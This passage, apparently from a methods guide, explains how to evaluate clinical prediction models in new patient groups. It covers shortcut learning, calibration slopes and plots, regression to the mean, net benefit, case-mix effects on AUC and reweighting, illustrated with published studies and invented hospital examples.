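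In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) found signs of this in real images. They trained networks the way several published Covid-19 models had been trained, with positive and negative X-rays from different sources. The networks lost half of their predictive performance on outside data. When the researchers swapped the small letters that mark left and right between a positive and a negative image, the predictions shifted towards the label of the image the letters came from. The shift was larger than when they swapped random patches of the same size.

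The half of the networks' performance that remained on the outside data may not have come from detecting disease. The networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both datasets, and patients' positions differed between positive and negative images in both. Any of these could have kept performance up. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that external validation alone may not reveal that a model depends on shortcuts.

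Testing the model on a group in which the shortcut and the outcome are unrelated would expose its reliance on the shortcut. In the two invented hospitals, an evaluator could select 100 patients from each combination of Covid-19 or no Covid-19 and portable or fixed machine. The model would be right for 200 of the 400, no better than chance. Testing it only on patients X-rayed with the portable machine would give an AUC of 0.5. Neither test requires a third hospital, because both hospitals have some patients in every combination.

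For the model that uses clinicians' orders, the equivalent group is patients for whom nobody has yet ordered a test, or patients of clinicians whose orders are less reliable. For a model that relies on which device made the recording, it is patients recorded on a device not usually used for their diagnosis.

Sometimes no such patients exist. In one of DeGrave and colleagues' datasets, every positive image came from one collection and every negative image from another, so no choice of patients could separate disease from source. The evaluator then has to collect new images or alter existing ones, as DeGrave's team did with the letters.

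The evaluator also has to think of the shortcut before testing for it. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that test whether image sharpness or contrast alone separates positive from negative X-rays. The networks detected both shortcuts in COVIDx, a popular public dataset, and neither in three others. Those three datasets could still contain other shortcuts, such as differences in patients' positions or in the letters on the film.

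## Checking calibration and the spread of predictions within each group

An average error of 13 mg/dL in patients over 75 could mean that the glucose model is 13 mg/dL too low for all of them, or that it is too high about as often as too low. The ward can correct the first problem by adding 13 to each prediction, but no such correction exists for the second. The AUC leaves out even more, because it depends only on the order of the predicted risks. An evaluator therefore also has to compare predicted and observed values directly within each group.

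### Predictions squeezed towards the middle

A model that extracts little information from a new group's data may predict nearly the same value for everyone in the group. In *Benchmarking Open-Source PPG Foundation Models for Biological Age Prediction*, Brag (2026) tested AI-PPG Age, a neural network trained on 212,231 people from UK Biobank to estimate age from the fingertip pulse waveform. Brag applied it unchanged to 906 surgical patients in Seoul aged 18 to 92, and all its predictions fell between 38 and 67.

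That is close to UK Biobank's recruitment age range of 40 to 69. The network's mean absolute error (MAE) was 11.50 years, about 3% lower than the 11.91 years from predicting the average age for everyone. Brag attributes this poor performance to the change from healthy volunteers to patients under anaesthesia. But the network's internal output contained more information about these patients' ages than its predictions showed. When Brag fitted a simple linear model to that output, using the ages of other patients in Seoul, the error fell to 9.72 years.

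Better models also squeeze their predictions into a narrow range, though less. The most accurate model in the comparison added body measurements, sex and blood pressure to the output of another network, and had an average error of 8.22 years. Its error was 5.6 years for patients in their fifties and 6.0 for those in their sixties, but 15.7 for those under 40 and 13.4 for those over 80. Predicting 61 for everyone would do about as well for patients in their fifties and better for those in their sixties, with errors of about 6 and 4 years if ages are evenly spread within each decade. The model's advantage over a constant prediction comes from the younger and older patients, even though its errors are largest for them.

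### Signed errors and regression to the mean

Arbatskiy, Balandin and colleagues (2026), in *Age-Associated Plasma Protein Signatures and Proteomic Age Estimation*, estimated the ages of 350 adults in Moscow from proteins in their blood. In cross-validation, the mean absolute error was 8.93 years, and the average signed error (predicted age minus true age) over the whole group works out at only −0.4 years. But the predictions were on average 8.95 years too high for people aged 18 to 24 and 10.29 years too low for people aged 75 and over.

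This pattern is an example of regression to the mean. A model trained to minimise squared error predicts the average outcome of people with the same inputs. If some 90-year-olds have the same protein levels as some 70-year-olds, the best prediction for all of them is somewhere in between. The less the inputs reveal, the closer the predictions move to the overall average. For a well-fitted linear model with normally distributed values,

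average signed error = −(1 − R²) × (true value − overall average).

R² was about 0.70 in the Moscow data, so predictions should err toward the average age by about 30% of a person's distance from it. The youngest and oldest groups are roughly 60 years apart, so their average signed errors should differ by about 18 years. The actual difference is 19 years, which is about what a well-fitted model with this much information would produce. A predicted age of 31 for a 22-year-old therefore doesn't show that his body is ageing too fast.

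(The 8.93 years is itself optimistic. The laboratory had processed the samples in an order related to age, and a model given only a sample's place in that order had an error of 3.98 years. When Arbatskiy and colleagues held out whole laboratory batches, the protein model's error rose to between 10.6 and 11.9 years.)

Regression to the mean appears when an evaluator groups people by the outcome. If a model makes the best use of its inputs, the pattern disappears when the evaluator groups people by something known at the time of prediction, such as an input. Age is the outcome in the Moscow study but an input to the glucose model. If the glucose model's predictions are 10 mg/dL too low on average for patients over 75, regression to the mean can't explain the error.

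### Errors that drift with age

The Mini-Mental State Examination (MMSE) is a 30-point test of memory and thinking. Some clinics use it to decide who may receive the new antibody drugs for Alzheimer's disease. *Streamlining eligibility assessment for Alzheimer's disease-modifying therapies* (Jannati, Toro-Serey and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that predicts the MMSE score from age and a three-minute tablet test in which people draw a clock and recall three words. The model's root mean squared error (RMSE) was 2.43 points for held-out participants from the study it was trained on and 2.62 points for 238 people from another study, a gap of only 0.19 points.

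The table shows the results in that other study.

| Group | People | RMSE | Average signed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 182 | 2.62 | −0.93 |
| Non-White | 56 | 2.60 | −0.62 |
| Women | 155 | 2.25 | −0.45 |
| Men | 83 | 3.19 | −1.64 |
| Under 60 | 46 | 2.08 | +0.24 |
| 60–69 | 83 | 2.25 | −0.28 |
| 70–79 | 53 | 2.70 | −1.26 |
| 80–89 | 56 | 3.34 | −2.25 |

Jannati and colleagues found few statistically significant differences between demographic groups and suggest that the predictions were fair. That seems reasonable for race, where the errors were nearly equal, but it is less convincing for sex. In their main test, they compared median errors and found no difference between men and women, but they found a clear difference when they compared means (p < 0.001).

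The drift with age is the most worrying result. Predictions for people in their eighties were 2.25 points too low on average (95% interval 1.64 to 2.91), and this offset accounts for nearly half of the group's mean squared error (2.25² / 3.34² ≈ 0.45). Clinics may require at least 20 or 22 points for the drugs, so the model could wrongly exclude some of the oldest patients, which is why Jannati and colleagues advise caution near these limits.

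Testing within the original study would probably not have revealed the problem, because the average signed error for people in their eighties was only −0.43, with an interval that included zero. Everyone in the other study had memory complaints, whatever their age, so age may have predicted their scores less well. The model without age had a slightly lower RMSE (2.28) in the original study and would be worth testing in the other one.

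### The calibration slope

The calibration slope shows whether predictions are too close together or too spread out. When the model predicts a quantity, the evaluator plots the true values against the predicted ones and fits a straight line, which should ideally have a slope of 1.

Suppose the glucose model predicts 110 mg/dL for a third of the ward's patients, 120 for another third and 130 for the rest. If the measured glucose in these three groups averages 100, 120 and 140, the slope is (140 − 100) / (130 − 110) = 2, and the predictions are only half as spread out as they should be. Recalibration could fix this by stretching the predictions. If the averages are instead 110, 120 and 130, the slope is 1. Individual patients' glucose may still range from 80 to 200, but stretching the predictions would make them worse, and improving them would require better information about these patients.

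For predicted risks, the evaluator fits the line on the log-odds scale, ln(p / (1 − p)). A slope below 1 means the risks are too extreme, with high ones too high and low ones too low. This often happens when a developer fits a complicated model to few patients. A slope above 1 means the risks are too close together.

A model can have the right calibration slope but predict too many or too few events overall, or the reverse. The heart-attack model that Riley and colleagues tested predicted about the right number of deaths overall, but its slope was 0.72. In a second example, a model for breast cancer recurrence had a slope of 1.10, with an interval that included 1, but 27% more patients had a recurrence than it predicted.

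An evaluator can't tell from how common the outcome is in a group whether a model's predicted risks will be too high or too low. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, describe a model for blocked coronary arteries developed on patients of whom 31% had the disease. In Innsbruck, the predicted risks were too high overall, even though 44% of patients there had the disease. They were also too extreme, with a calibration slope of 0.63.

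### Drawing a calibration plot

A calibration plot shows the observed rate against the predicted risk, so a perfectly calibrated model follows the diagonal. Many researchers divide patients into ten equal groups by predicted risk and plot one point for each. Riley and colleagues recommend a smooth curve through all the patients' data, with a confidence interval. In their heart-attack data, nine of the ten groups had predicted risks below 20% and the tenth averaged about 40%, so plotting only ten points would have hidden most of the model's overestimation of high risks.

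They also advise adding a histogram of the predictions below the curve. In an unseen group, the histogram is as important as the curve, because a model whose predictions are squeezed into a narrow range can produce a short curve that lies on the diagonal.

Each group the evaluator named in advance needs its own calibration plot. If a model predicts a 20% risk for equal numbers of women and men, and 10% of the women and 30% of the men have the outcome, a plot that combines them will show perfect agreement at that point. Van Calster and colleagues cite a suggested minimum of 200 patients with the outcome and 200 without for a reliable curve. They consider it defensible to report only the overall level and the slope for smaller groups.

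### A wrong risk level with the right ranking

In an invented example, a model predicts a risk of 5% for 100 patients, 10% for another 100 and 20% for a third 100. In the development population these risks are exactly right. In an unseen group they are half what they should be:

| Predicted risk | Expected cases | Observed cases |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | 10 |
| 10% | 10 | 20 |
| 20% | 20 | 40 |
| All 300 patients | 35 | 70 |

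The ratio of observed to expected cases is 70/35 = 2. But the model still ranks the three sets of patients in the right order, and the AUC rises from 0.66 in the development population to 0.69 in the unseen group. The performance gap is slightly negative, so an evaluator who looked only at the AUC would conclude that the model works at least as well in the unseen group.

The difference affects who gets treated. If doctors treat everyone with a predicted risk of 15% or more, they treat only the 100 patients with the highest predictions. The 100 patients in the middle go untreated, even though their true risk is 20%.

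Real models can differ in the same way. Van Calster and colleagues compare two models that predict heart disease and stroke, tested on two million people in the UK. QRISK2 had an AUC of 0.771 and was well calibrated, while a version of the older Framingham model had an AUC of 0.776 but overestimated risk. At the traditional treatment threshold of 20%, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 and the Framingham model 206. Choosing the Framingham model for its slightly higher AUC would nearly double the number of men selected for treatment.

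### Net benefit

Net benefit combines ranking and calibration into a measure of how good the resulting decisions are. Its formula is:

net benefit = (correct treatments / n) − (wrong treatments / n) × t / (1 − t),

where n is the number of patients and t is the risk threshold for treatment. The threshold sets the weight because it expresses how doctors balance the two. Someone who treats at a risk of 15% accepts up to 85 unnecessary treatments for every 15 necessary ones, so one unnecessary treatment counts for 15/85 ≈ 0.18 of a necessary one.

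At this threshold, the example model recommends treatment for 100 patients in the unseen group, of whom 40 have the outcome and 60 don't. Its net benefit is 40/300 − (60/300 × 15/85) ≈ 0.098. For every 100 patients, that is as good as treating 9.8 who have the outcome and none who don't. The evaluator then does the same calculation for the alternatives. Suppose 110 of the patients are over 80 and 45 of them have the outcome.

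| Who gets treated | With the outcome | Without it | Net benefit per 100 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| No one | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Everyone | 70 | 230 | 9.8 |
| Patients the model selects | 40 | 60 | 9.8 |
| Patients over 80 | 45 | 65 | 11.2 |
| Patients the model would select with correct risks | 60 | 140 | 11.8 |

As it stands, the model is no better than treating everyone and worse than using an age limit. If its predicted risks were correct, it would be slightly better than the age limit, so its ranking of patients contains some useful information.

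Hoessly (2026), in *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none*, gives two conditions that explain such results. A model is better than treating no one if the outcome rate among the patients it selects is above the threshold. It is better than treating everyone if the rate among the patients it does not select is below the threshold. Here 30 of the 200 patients not selected have the outcome. That rate of 15% equals the threshold, so the model ties with treating everyone. Underestimating risk tends to cause this failure because it leaves high-risk patients untreated.

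Sadatsafavi and colleagues therefore subtract the net benefit of the better of the two default strategies from the model's. The difference can be small even for a model with an excellent AUC. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of ADNEX, a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. The AUC was 0.91 in 894 women, 434 of whom had cancer. At a threshold of 10% for more extensive surgery, the model selected 414 of the women with cancer and 164 of those without, for a net benefit of 0.44. Performing the more extensive surgery on all 894 women would give 0.43.

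Using the model would spare 296 women without cancer the extensive operation, but miss 20 women with cancer. At this threshold, each missed cancer counts as much as nine unnecessary operations, so the model is still worth using, with a net gain equivalent to avoiding 296 − (20 × 9) = 116 unnecessary operations.

Doctors and patients disagree about thresholds, so evaluators usually plot net benefit over a range of them, which is called a decision curve. At thresholds below 38%, the breast-cancer model that Riley and colleagues tested was no better than treating everyone. The plot should also include the best one-input rule. No model consistently beat that rule in the London Covid-19 data.

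### Well-calibrated risks in too narrow a range

A well-calibrated model can still give doctors no information they can act on. In *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts*, Bertsimas, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied patients at six hospitals who had surgery for bowel cancer that had spread to the liver. They built models to predict the risk that the cancer would return within five years and tested each one at the other hospitals. They measured calibration error as the average distance between the predicted risk and the observed recurrence rate among patients with that predicted risk.

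A model's error depended heavily on the test site. Among patients treated with surgery alone, the cancer returned in 78% at Johns Hopkins. The model developed there had an error below 0.10 in Rotterdam and Yokohama, where recurrence was about as common, but nearly 0.35 in Graz, where the cancer returned in only 38%. A developer who had tested the model only in Rotterdam and Yokohama would have had two successful external validations.

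The model from Graz was well calibrated at the Cleveland Clinic, where recurrence was also less common. But its predictions there ranged only from about 20% to 45%, which helps to explain why its decision curve largely overlapped with that of treating everyone. If doctors give chemotherapy to patients whose predicted risk is above a threshold, the model selects every patient at thresholds below 20% and no one at thresholds above 45%. It can only separate patients at thresholds in between, and even there it did little better than treating everyone.

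By contrast, the models from Rotterdam and Yokohama predicted risks from about 30% to 90% at Johns Hopkins, and were better than both default strategies over a useful range of thresholds. Bertsimas and colleagues conclude that a model needs enough spread in its predictions as well as good calibration. The Graz model's risks roughly matched the observed rates in Cleveland, so artificially spreading them out would make them wrong. Doctors there would need a model that uses more information about each patient.

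### Patients in whom the outcome changes

The geriatric ward doesn't need a model to tell it that a patient with steady glucose will stay steady. It needs to know whose glucose is about to rise or fall, but these patients may be too few to have much effect on an average. Suppose glucose stays nearly the same in 80 of 100 patients and changes sharply in the other 20:

| | MAE, 80 steady patients | MAE, 20 changing patients | MAE, all patients |
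|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 5 | 40 | 12 |
| Model B | 10 | 20 | 12 |

The two models have the same overall error, but model B is much better for the patients the ward is worried about.

This comparison has a weakness, because nobody knows in advance which 20 patients will change. Regression to the mean makes even the best model underestimate the largest changes. As with the low-glucose alarms, results for these patients alone also leave out the false alarms. The evaluator should therefore report both the share of patients with a sharp rise whom the model flagged and the share of flagged patients who had a sharp rise. Van Calster and colleagues consider the second kind of figure more relevant to doctors, because a doctor knows the prediction but not yet the outcome.

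A calibration plot of glucose levels can hide a complete failure to predict change, because the last reading is part of both the prediction and the outcome. In an earlier invented example, the model's predicted changes had a root mean square of 12 mg/dL and were unrelated to the real changes in the unseen group. If the last readings in that group have a standard deviation of 40 mg/dL and are unrelated to either set of changes, the calibration slope for glucose levels is 40² / (40² + 12²) ≈ 0.92, which looks good. If the evaluator subtracts the last reading from both the predicted and the measured values and plots the changes, the slope is zero.

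This check requires at least two measurements of each person. Jannati and colleagues had only one pair of tests per participant, and they note that their results don't show whether the predicted score would fall as a person's memory got worse. A clinic could find that the model separates healthy people from those with dementia and still not know whether it can track changes in one patient over a year of treatment.

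## Separating an easier patient mix from a sound model

A model's AUC can fall from 0.76 to 0.71 in a new group because its predictions are worse there, or because the patients' true risks are closer together and harder to rank. It can also stay at 0.76 because an easier mix of patients makes up for worse predictions. An evaluator can often tell these cases apart by calculating the AUC a correct model would have had in the new group.

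### Why the AUC depends on the case mix

If every patient in a group has nearly the same risk, which patients have the outcome depends mostly on chance, and even a perfect model's AUC will be close to 0.5. The more the patients' risks differ, the higher a perfect model's AUC.

For a rare outcome, the relation is easy to derive. Let L be a patient's true log-odds of the outcome. Suppose that the model predicts L exactly and that L is normally distributed in the group, with mean m and standard deviation s.

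When the outcome is rare, a patient's risk is almost equal to the odds, e^L, so the patients who have the outcome are like a sample drawn from the group with probability proportional to e^L. Multiplying the normal distribution of L by e^L and rescaling it gives another normal distribution with the same standard deviation, s, and an average of m + s². The patients without the outcome are nearly the whole group, so their average is about m.

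Now pick one patient with the outcome and one without. The difference between their log-odds has an average of s² and a standard deviation of √(s² + s²) = s√2. The AUC is the chance that this difference is positive:

AUC ≈ Φ(s² / (s√2)) = Φ(s/√2),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z.

| Spread of log-odds, s | Odds of a patient one standard deviation above average | AUC of a correct model |
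|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2.2 times the average patient's | 0.71 |
| 1.0 | 2.7 times | 0.76 |
| 1.2 | 3.3 times | 0.80 |

The average, m, drops out, so only the spread matters. (The AUC is slightly lower for common outcomes. If half the patients have the outcome, an s of 1.0 gives about 0.74.)

Suppose a model is correct in its development population, where s, which reflects how varied the patients are, is 1.0 and the AUC is 0.76. In a more uniform group with an s of 0.8, its AUC drops to 0.71 even if every predicted risk is still right. In a more varied group with an s of 1.2, a correct model would reach 0.80. If this model scores 0.76 there, its performance gap is zero even though its AUC is 0.04 lower than a correct model's would be.

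A model's AUC can vary with the kind of hospital where it is tested. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a test of several models for diagnosing ovarian cancer at 17 centres in seven countries. Every model had a higher AUC at oncology centres (0.90 to 0.95) than at the other centres (0.85 to 0.93). A developer who had built one of these models at the other centres and tested it at oncology centres would probably have found a negative gap, with a higher AUC in testing than in development.

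The tumour was malignant in 26% of patients at oncology centres and 10% elsewhere. A higher outcome rate does not in itself raise a correct model's AUC, but a wider range of patients would. By the rare-outcome formula, which is only rough here, an AUC of 0.95 corresponds to an s of about 2.3 and an AUC of 0.93 to about 2.1, so a spread about 10% wider would be enough to explain the gap. The range of patients did differ between centres. In the nine largest, the standard deviation of age varied from 14 to 19 years.

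Staff may also have examined patients differently. In another study of ovarian tumours, with 40 clinicians at 19 hospitals, differences between the clinicians who took the histories accounted for about 20% of the variation in recorded hormone treatment. The AUCs alone can't show how much of the difference comes from the patients and how much from the measurements.

### The AUC to expect if the model were correct

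Vergouwe, Moons and Steyerberg (2010), in *External validity of risk models*, proposed benchmark values to separate the effect of case mix from that of wrong coefficients (the weights a model gives its inputs). One benchmark is the AUC the model would have in the new group if all its predicted risks were correct.

An evaluator can calculate the benchmark for a patient group from the predicted risks alone, before knowing the outcomes. Take two patients with predicted risks of 20% and 5%. If the risks are right, the chance that only the first has the outcome is 0.20 × 0.95 = 0.19, and the chance that only the second has it is 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.04. When exactly one of them has the outcome, the model ranks them correctly 0.19 / 0.23 ≈ 83% of the time. To get the benchmark, the evaluator adds up the numerators and denominators separately over all pairs of patients, counting tied predictions as half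 correct, and divides the first total by the second.

Van Klaveren, Gönen and colleagues call their version model-based concordance (*A new concordance measure for risk prediction models in external validation settings*, 2016). It also works for models that predict the time until an event, even when some patients leave the study before having the event.

The benchmark divides a change in AUC into two parts. The change in the benchmark between the two populations is the effect of case mix, and any difference between the benchmark and the observed AUC in the new group suggests that the model's predictions don't fit that group. In the invented example, the more varied case mix should have raised the AUC from 0.76 to 0.80, but poor fit lowered it back to 0.76.

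Van Calster and colleagues report a test of 104 models for cardiovascular disease in which the median AUC fell from 0.76 in the development data to 0.64 in new data. After adjustment for differences between the patients, the median in the new data was 0.68, so about a third of the fall came from the new patients being more similar to one another. This is plausible because the new data came from clinical trials, which often admit a narrower case mix. The other two thirds need another explanation, such as overfitting.

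The benchmark is accurate only if the predicted risks are. Suppose an overfitted model's predicted log-odds have a standard deviation of 2 in both populations, but its calibration slope is 0.5, so the predictions are twice as spread out as they should be. The benchmark is then 0.92 in both, although the model's AUC is 0.76. *The calibrated model-based concordance improved assessment of discriminative ability in patient clusters* describes a version that first recalibrates the predictions to the new group, which would give 0.76 in this example.

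The benchmark also doesn't show whether the predicted risks are all too high or all too low. In the earlier invented example where every patient's true risk was double the predicted risk, the observed AUC (0.69) was still higher than the benchmark (0.66).

Calibration is a more direct check. If only the case mix has changed and the model was correct, its predicted risks will still match the observed rates. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model of death in hospital from Covid-19, tested on 24 groups of patients whose average ages ranged from 45 to 71. The expected range for its AUC in a new group was 0.63 to 0.87, and differences in case mix might explain much of that range. But the expected range for its calibration slope was 0.34 to 0.66. A slope this far below 1 means the predicted risks are too extreme, and case mix is an unlikely explanation for that happening in almost every group.

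### Refitting the model in the new group

The other benchmark, as *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models* explains, is the AUC of a model refitted to patients in the new group. Refitting requires outcomes for enough of those patients to build a model. If the original model scores 0.76 and the refitted one 0.80, the original weights don't use all the predictive information in the inputs. If the refitted one also scores 0.76, the inputs are less predictive for these patients, and changing the weights won't help.

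*Wisdom of the CROUD* allows a similar comparison for models that predict who will develop opioid use disorder after receiving an opioid. The developers built one model on each of four American insurance databases and tested each model on the other three. They selected inputs separately for each model, so the local models are a slightly looser standard than refitted ones.

| Model built on | Tested on | AUC, home → new | Gap | Local model's AUC | Shortfall |
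|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optum | Medicaid (people on low incomes) | 0.77 → 0.81 | −0.04 | 0.85 | 0.04 |
| Medicaid | Optum | 0.85 → 0.68 | +0.17 | 0.77 | 0.09 |
| Medicaid | Medicare supplement (retirees) | 0.85 → 0.76 | +0.09 | 0.76 | 0.00 |

The Optum model seems to perform better among Medicaid patients only because they are easier to rank. The Medicaid model's performance drops by 0.09 among retirees, but a model built on retirees does no better. That comparison is weak because only 144 of the 384,424 retirees developed the disorder, and the 95% interval for the model built on retirees runs from 0.67 to 0.84.

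The refitted model must also be tested on patients who were not used to refit it. In *Impact of correlation of predictors on discrimination of risk models*, no model from another population had a higher AUC than the local model, but the local models were tested on the same patients used to build them.

Refitting can also show that a model's weights are fine and that it has a different problem, such as poor calibration. *Development of risk models of incident hypertension using machine learning* tested the American Framingham risk model for high blood pressure on 17,852 people in Norway. The original and refitted versions had practically the same AUC, between 0.787 and 0.789, but the original overestimated risk. A simple recalibration brought its net benefit close to that of the best new models.

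### Telling the two populations apart

Benchmarks show how a change in patients affects the AUC, but not which patients are different. A membership model can identify those patients by predicting which dataset each patient comes from.

If the membership model can hardly separate the two datasets and performance still falls, the recorded characteristics can't explain the fall. The evaluator should suspect overfitting, a change in measurement or a change in the outcome itself. Good performance in a dataset that is easy to tell apart from the development data is stronger evidence that the prediction model works in other patient groups. Debray and colleagues' model of blood clots in the leg performed adequately in all three validation samples, including the two that differed noticeably from the development data, and needed no extensive updating.

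A high membership AUC doesn't show whether the new patients are easier or harder to predict. If everyone in the new group is ten years older but the ages are just as varied, the membership model will separate the groups well, while a correct risk model's AUC may not change. The spread of the predicted log-odds is a better indicator of how easy the patients are to predict.

### Reweighting patients

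The membership model's predictions can also serve as weights that make one population resemble the other. To make the development patients resemble the new group, the evaluator gives each of them the weight

w = (probability of belonging to the new group / probability of belonging to the development data) × (number of development patients / number of new patients).

If the two datasets are equally large and the membership model gives a development patient a 60% chance of belonging to the new group, that patient's weight is 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5. The prediction model's weighted error estimates how well it would perform if only the patient mix had changed. Elayan and colleagues use such weights to build models, but an evaluator can also use them to test models. An evaluator can also do the reverse and weight the new patients to resemble the development population.

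The membership model has to describe the differences between the groups correctly. In a simulation study, de Jong, Hoogland and colleagues (2023) found that weighting gave unbiased estimates of a prediction model's ranking ability only when the membership model allowed for curved as well as straight-line relations. The patients available for weighting also had to include every kind of patient in the target population.

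### Splitting the gap between patients and predictions

Reweighting the error divides the performance gap into a part due to different patients and a part due to a changed relation between inputs and outcome. Wan and colleagues explain that machine-learning researchers call the first change covariate shift and the second concept shift. In 2023, Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky proposed a method for splitting the change in performance.

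Suppose that half of the glucose model's patients aged 40 to 64 use insulin, compared with a quarter of those over 75, and that glucose is harder to predict in insulin users. Errors are mean absolute errors in mg/dL.

| Patients | Share, 40–64 | Share, over 75 | Error, 40–64 | Error, over 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without insulin | 50% | 75% | 6 | 9 |
| With insulin | 50% | 25% | 18 | 25 |
| All | 100% | 100% | 12 | 13 |

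To match the ward's mix, the evaluator gives each younger insulin user a weight of 0.25 / 0.50 = 0.5 and every other younger patient a weight of 0.75 / 0.50 = 1.5. The younger patients' error then becomes 0.75 × 6 + 0.25 × 18 = 9 mg/dL, and the gap splits as follows:

different patients: 9 − 12 = −3

larger errors for the same kind of patient: 13 − 9 = +4

performance gap: −3 + 4 = +1

The model's errors are much larger on the ward for both kinds of patient, but the ward has fewer patients who are hard to predict, so the overall error rises much less than the error for either kind.

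The split depends on the order of the two steps. If the evaluator applies the ward's errors to the younger group's mix first, the error rises from 12 to 17 mg/dL (+5) and then falls to 13 (−4). Both orders are correct, so a report should state which one it uses.

The +4 also doesn't prove that the model is wrong about older patients, because their least achievable error may be higher too.

Comparing average predicted risk with actual mortality can sometimes roughly separate a change in patients from other changes, without any weights. Van Calster and colleagues describe EuroSCORE, which predicts death in hospital after heart surgery, in 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. The average predicted risk rose from 5.6% to 7.6%, so patients had become frailer or had more serious conditions, at least as far as the model's inputs show. Yet actual mortality fell from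 4.1% to 2.8%. If EuroSCORE's inputs measure the change in patients correctly, that change alone should have raised mortality by 2.0 percentage points. Mortality instead fell by 1.3 points, so better care and other changes would account for a drop of 3.3 points. The AUC did not reflect these changes, staying between 0.79 and 0.85 with no systematic decline.

### Judging a model by how familiar the patients are

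Azizmalayeri and colleagues combined reweighting with a score for each patient to compare familiar and unfamiliar patients. They used records of 10,693 patients from the five largest hospitals in the Dutch registry, 3.3% of whom died within 30 days of a heart-valve replacement. Treating each hospital in turn as the new one, they built a logistic regression model on 80% of the patients from the other four, then tested it on the remaining 20% and on the new hospital's patients.

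They measured performance with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted risk of death and the outcome (1 for death, 0 for survival). A lower score is better. Unlike the AUC, a group's Brier score is the weighted average of its subgroups' scores.

At four of the five hospitals, the score differed from the internal one in a way that would normally count against the model. When the team reweighted the new patients to resemble the development population, the difference shrank or disappeared at Hospitals 1, 3 and 4 but remained at Hospital 5. The team suggests that patients at Hospital 5 may have different outcomes from patients with the same inputs elsewhere, because mortality there was 2.8% even after weighting, compared with 3.4% at the other hospitals. This is uncertain because Hospital 5 had only about 45 deaths among its 1,672 patients (2.7% before weighting).

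The team also divided each new hospital's patients by familiarity, counting patients as unfamiliar if the autoencoder reconstructed their data less accurately than it did for 90% of the development patients. The Brier score was markedly worse for unfamiliar patients at all five hospitals. At Hospital 4, the error rose gradually as patients became less familiar, then sharply in the least familiar tenth.

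Azizmalayeri and colleagues recommend adapting the model at Hospitals 1, 4 and 5, where unfamiliar patients made up a substantial share. Hospitals 2 and 3 had few unfamiliar patients, so staff there could use the model as it is if the software flags those patients and withholds their predictions.

However, a worse Brier score can come from sicker patients rather than a worse model. If the true risk is 3% for everyone and the model predicts exactly that, the expected Brier score is 0.03 × 0.97 ≈ 0.029. If the true risk is 8%, a perfect prediction scores 0.074. Unfamiliar patients may well be sicker, which would raise their score however good the model is. An evaluator can check this by averaging p(1 − p) over each group's predicted risks p, which gives the Brier score to expect if the model were correct. The familiar and unfamiliar patients also differed in AUC, but AUC depends on how much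 risk varies within each group.

### Estimating performance from summary statistics

Hospitals often can't share individual records, but many can share a table of averages. *Estimating Model Performance on External Samples from Their Limited Statistical Characteristics* (El-Hay and Yanover, 2022) proposes a way to estimate a model's performance at another hospital from such a table. The evaluator weights the patients in their own data until the weighted averages resemble those in the table, then uses the model's weighted performance on those patients as the estimate.

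In *Estimating model performance on external data sources from their summary statistics*, El-Hay, Reps and Yanover (2023) tested the method on five American databases, each with between 205,789 and 3.3 million patients taking medication for major depression. They built models to predict five outcomes within a year, such as fractures and seizures. One version of each model used only age and sex, and the other added 84 items of medical history. Because they had the full records, they could compare each estimate with the model's true performance on the external database.

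For most of the larger models, the estimated AUC was closer to the true external AUC than the internal AUC was. The estimates for the age-and-sex models were less reliable, and some were further from the true external AUC than the internal AUC was. In some of these cases, the method's built-in checks had prevented an estimate for the larger model, which suggests that the patients differed in ways not visible from age and sex alone.

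The estimated Brier scores were very accurate for both versions, but they were easy to estimate because each outcome occurred in only about 0.3% to 5% of patients. When outcomes are this rare, almost any reasonable model has a Brier score close to the outcome rate, which would normally be clear from the shared statistics.

In this test, the tables gave separate figures for patients with and without the outcome, so the other site had to know its patients' outcomes. If a table describes the patients but not their outcomes, the method can still estimate the effect of a different case mix. El-Hay and colleagues recommend using the method to compare candidate models and rule out poor ones early, but expect that a real external validation will usually still be necessary.

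### No overlap, unmeasured differences and unstable weights

Weighting can't match patients aged 40 to 64 to patients over 75 on age, because the two age ranges don't overlap. In one of El-Hay and colleagues' databases, 97.2% of patients were 65 or older, compared with 0.7% in another, and the method gave no estimate where it detected too little overlap. The geriatric ward can match the two age groups on insulin use and the other inputs, as in the example above, but it has to leave out age. Any effect of age then counts as a changed relation. Refitting the model on the ward's own patients avoids this problem because it doesn't use data from the younger patients.

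If a difference was not recorded, or the evaluator left it out, its effect is also assigned to the wrong part of the split. Van Calster and colleagues describe a neural network that detected hip fractures on X-rays with an AUC of 0.78. The AUC fell to 0.67 when the researchers matched patients with and without fractures on age, sex, body mass index, pain and recent falls, and to 0.52 when they also matched on factors including the scanner and the urgency of the request. Adjusting only for patient characteristics would have made the network appear able to detect fractures when it had almost no such ability.

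Weights become unstable when a kind of patient is rare in one population and common in the other. Suppose 10 of 1,000 development patients have kidney failure, but half the patients in the new group do. Each of the 10 gets a weight of 50, and each of the other 990 gets a weight of about 0.5. The effective sample size, (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights), is then about 40, so the weighted average is roughly as uncertain as one from 40 patients. A single unusual patient with kidney failure could change it considerably.

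Capping the weights makes the estimate steadier but less relevant. With a cap of 10, patients with kidney failure would make up only 17% of the weighted group instead of 50%. An evaluator here would learn more by collecting outcomes for another hundred patients with kidney failure than by adjusting the weights in any way.

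## Reaching a verdict and reporting it

An evaluator who has run all these tests on one patient group will have about a dozen results, some in the model's favour and some against it. The invented evaluation below shows how to reach a decision from such results.

### A complete evaluation

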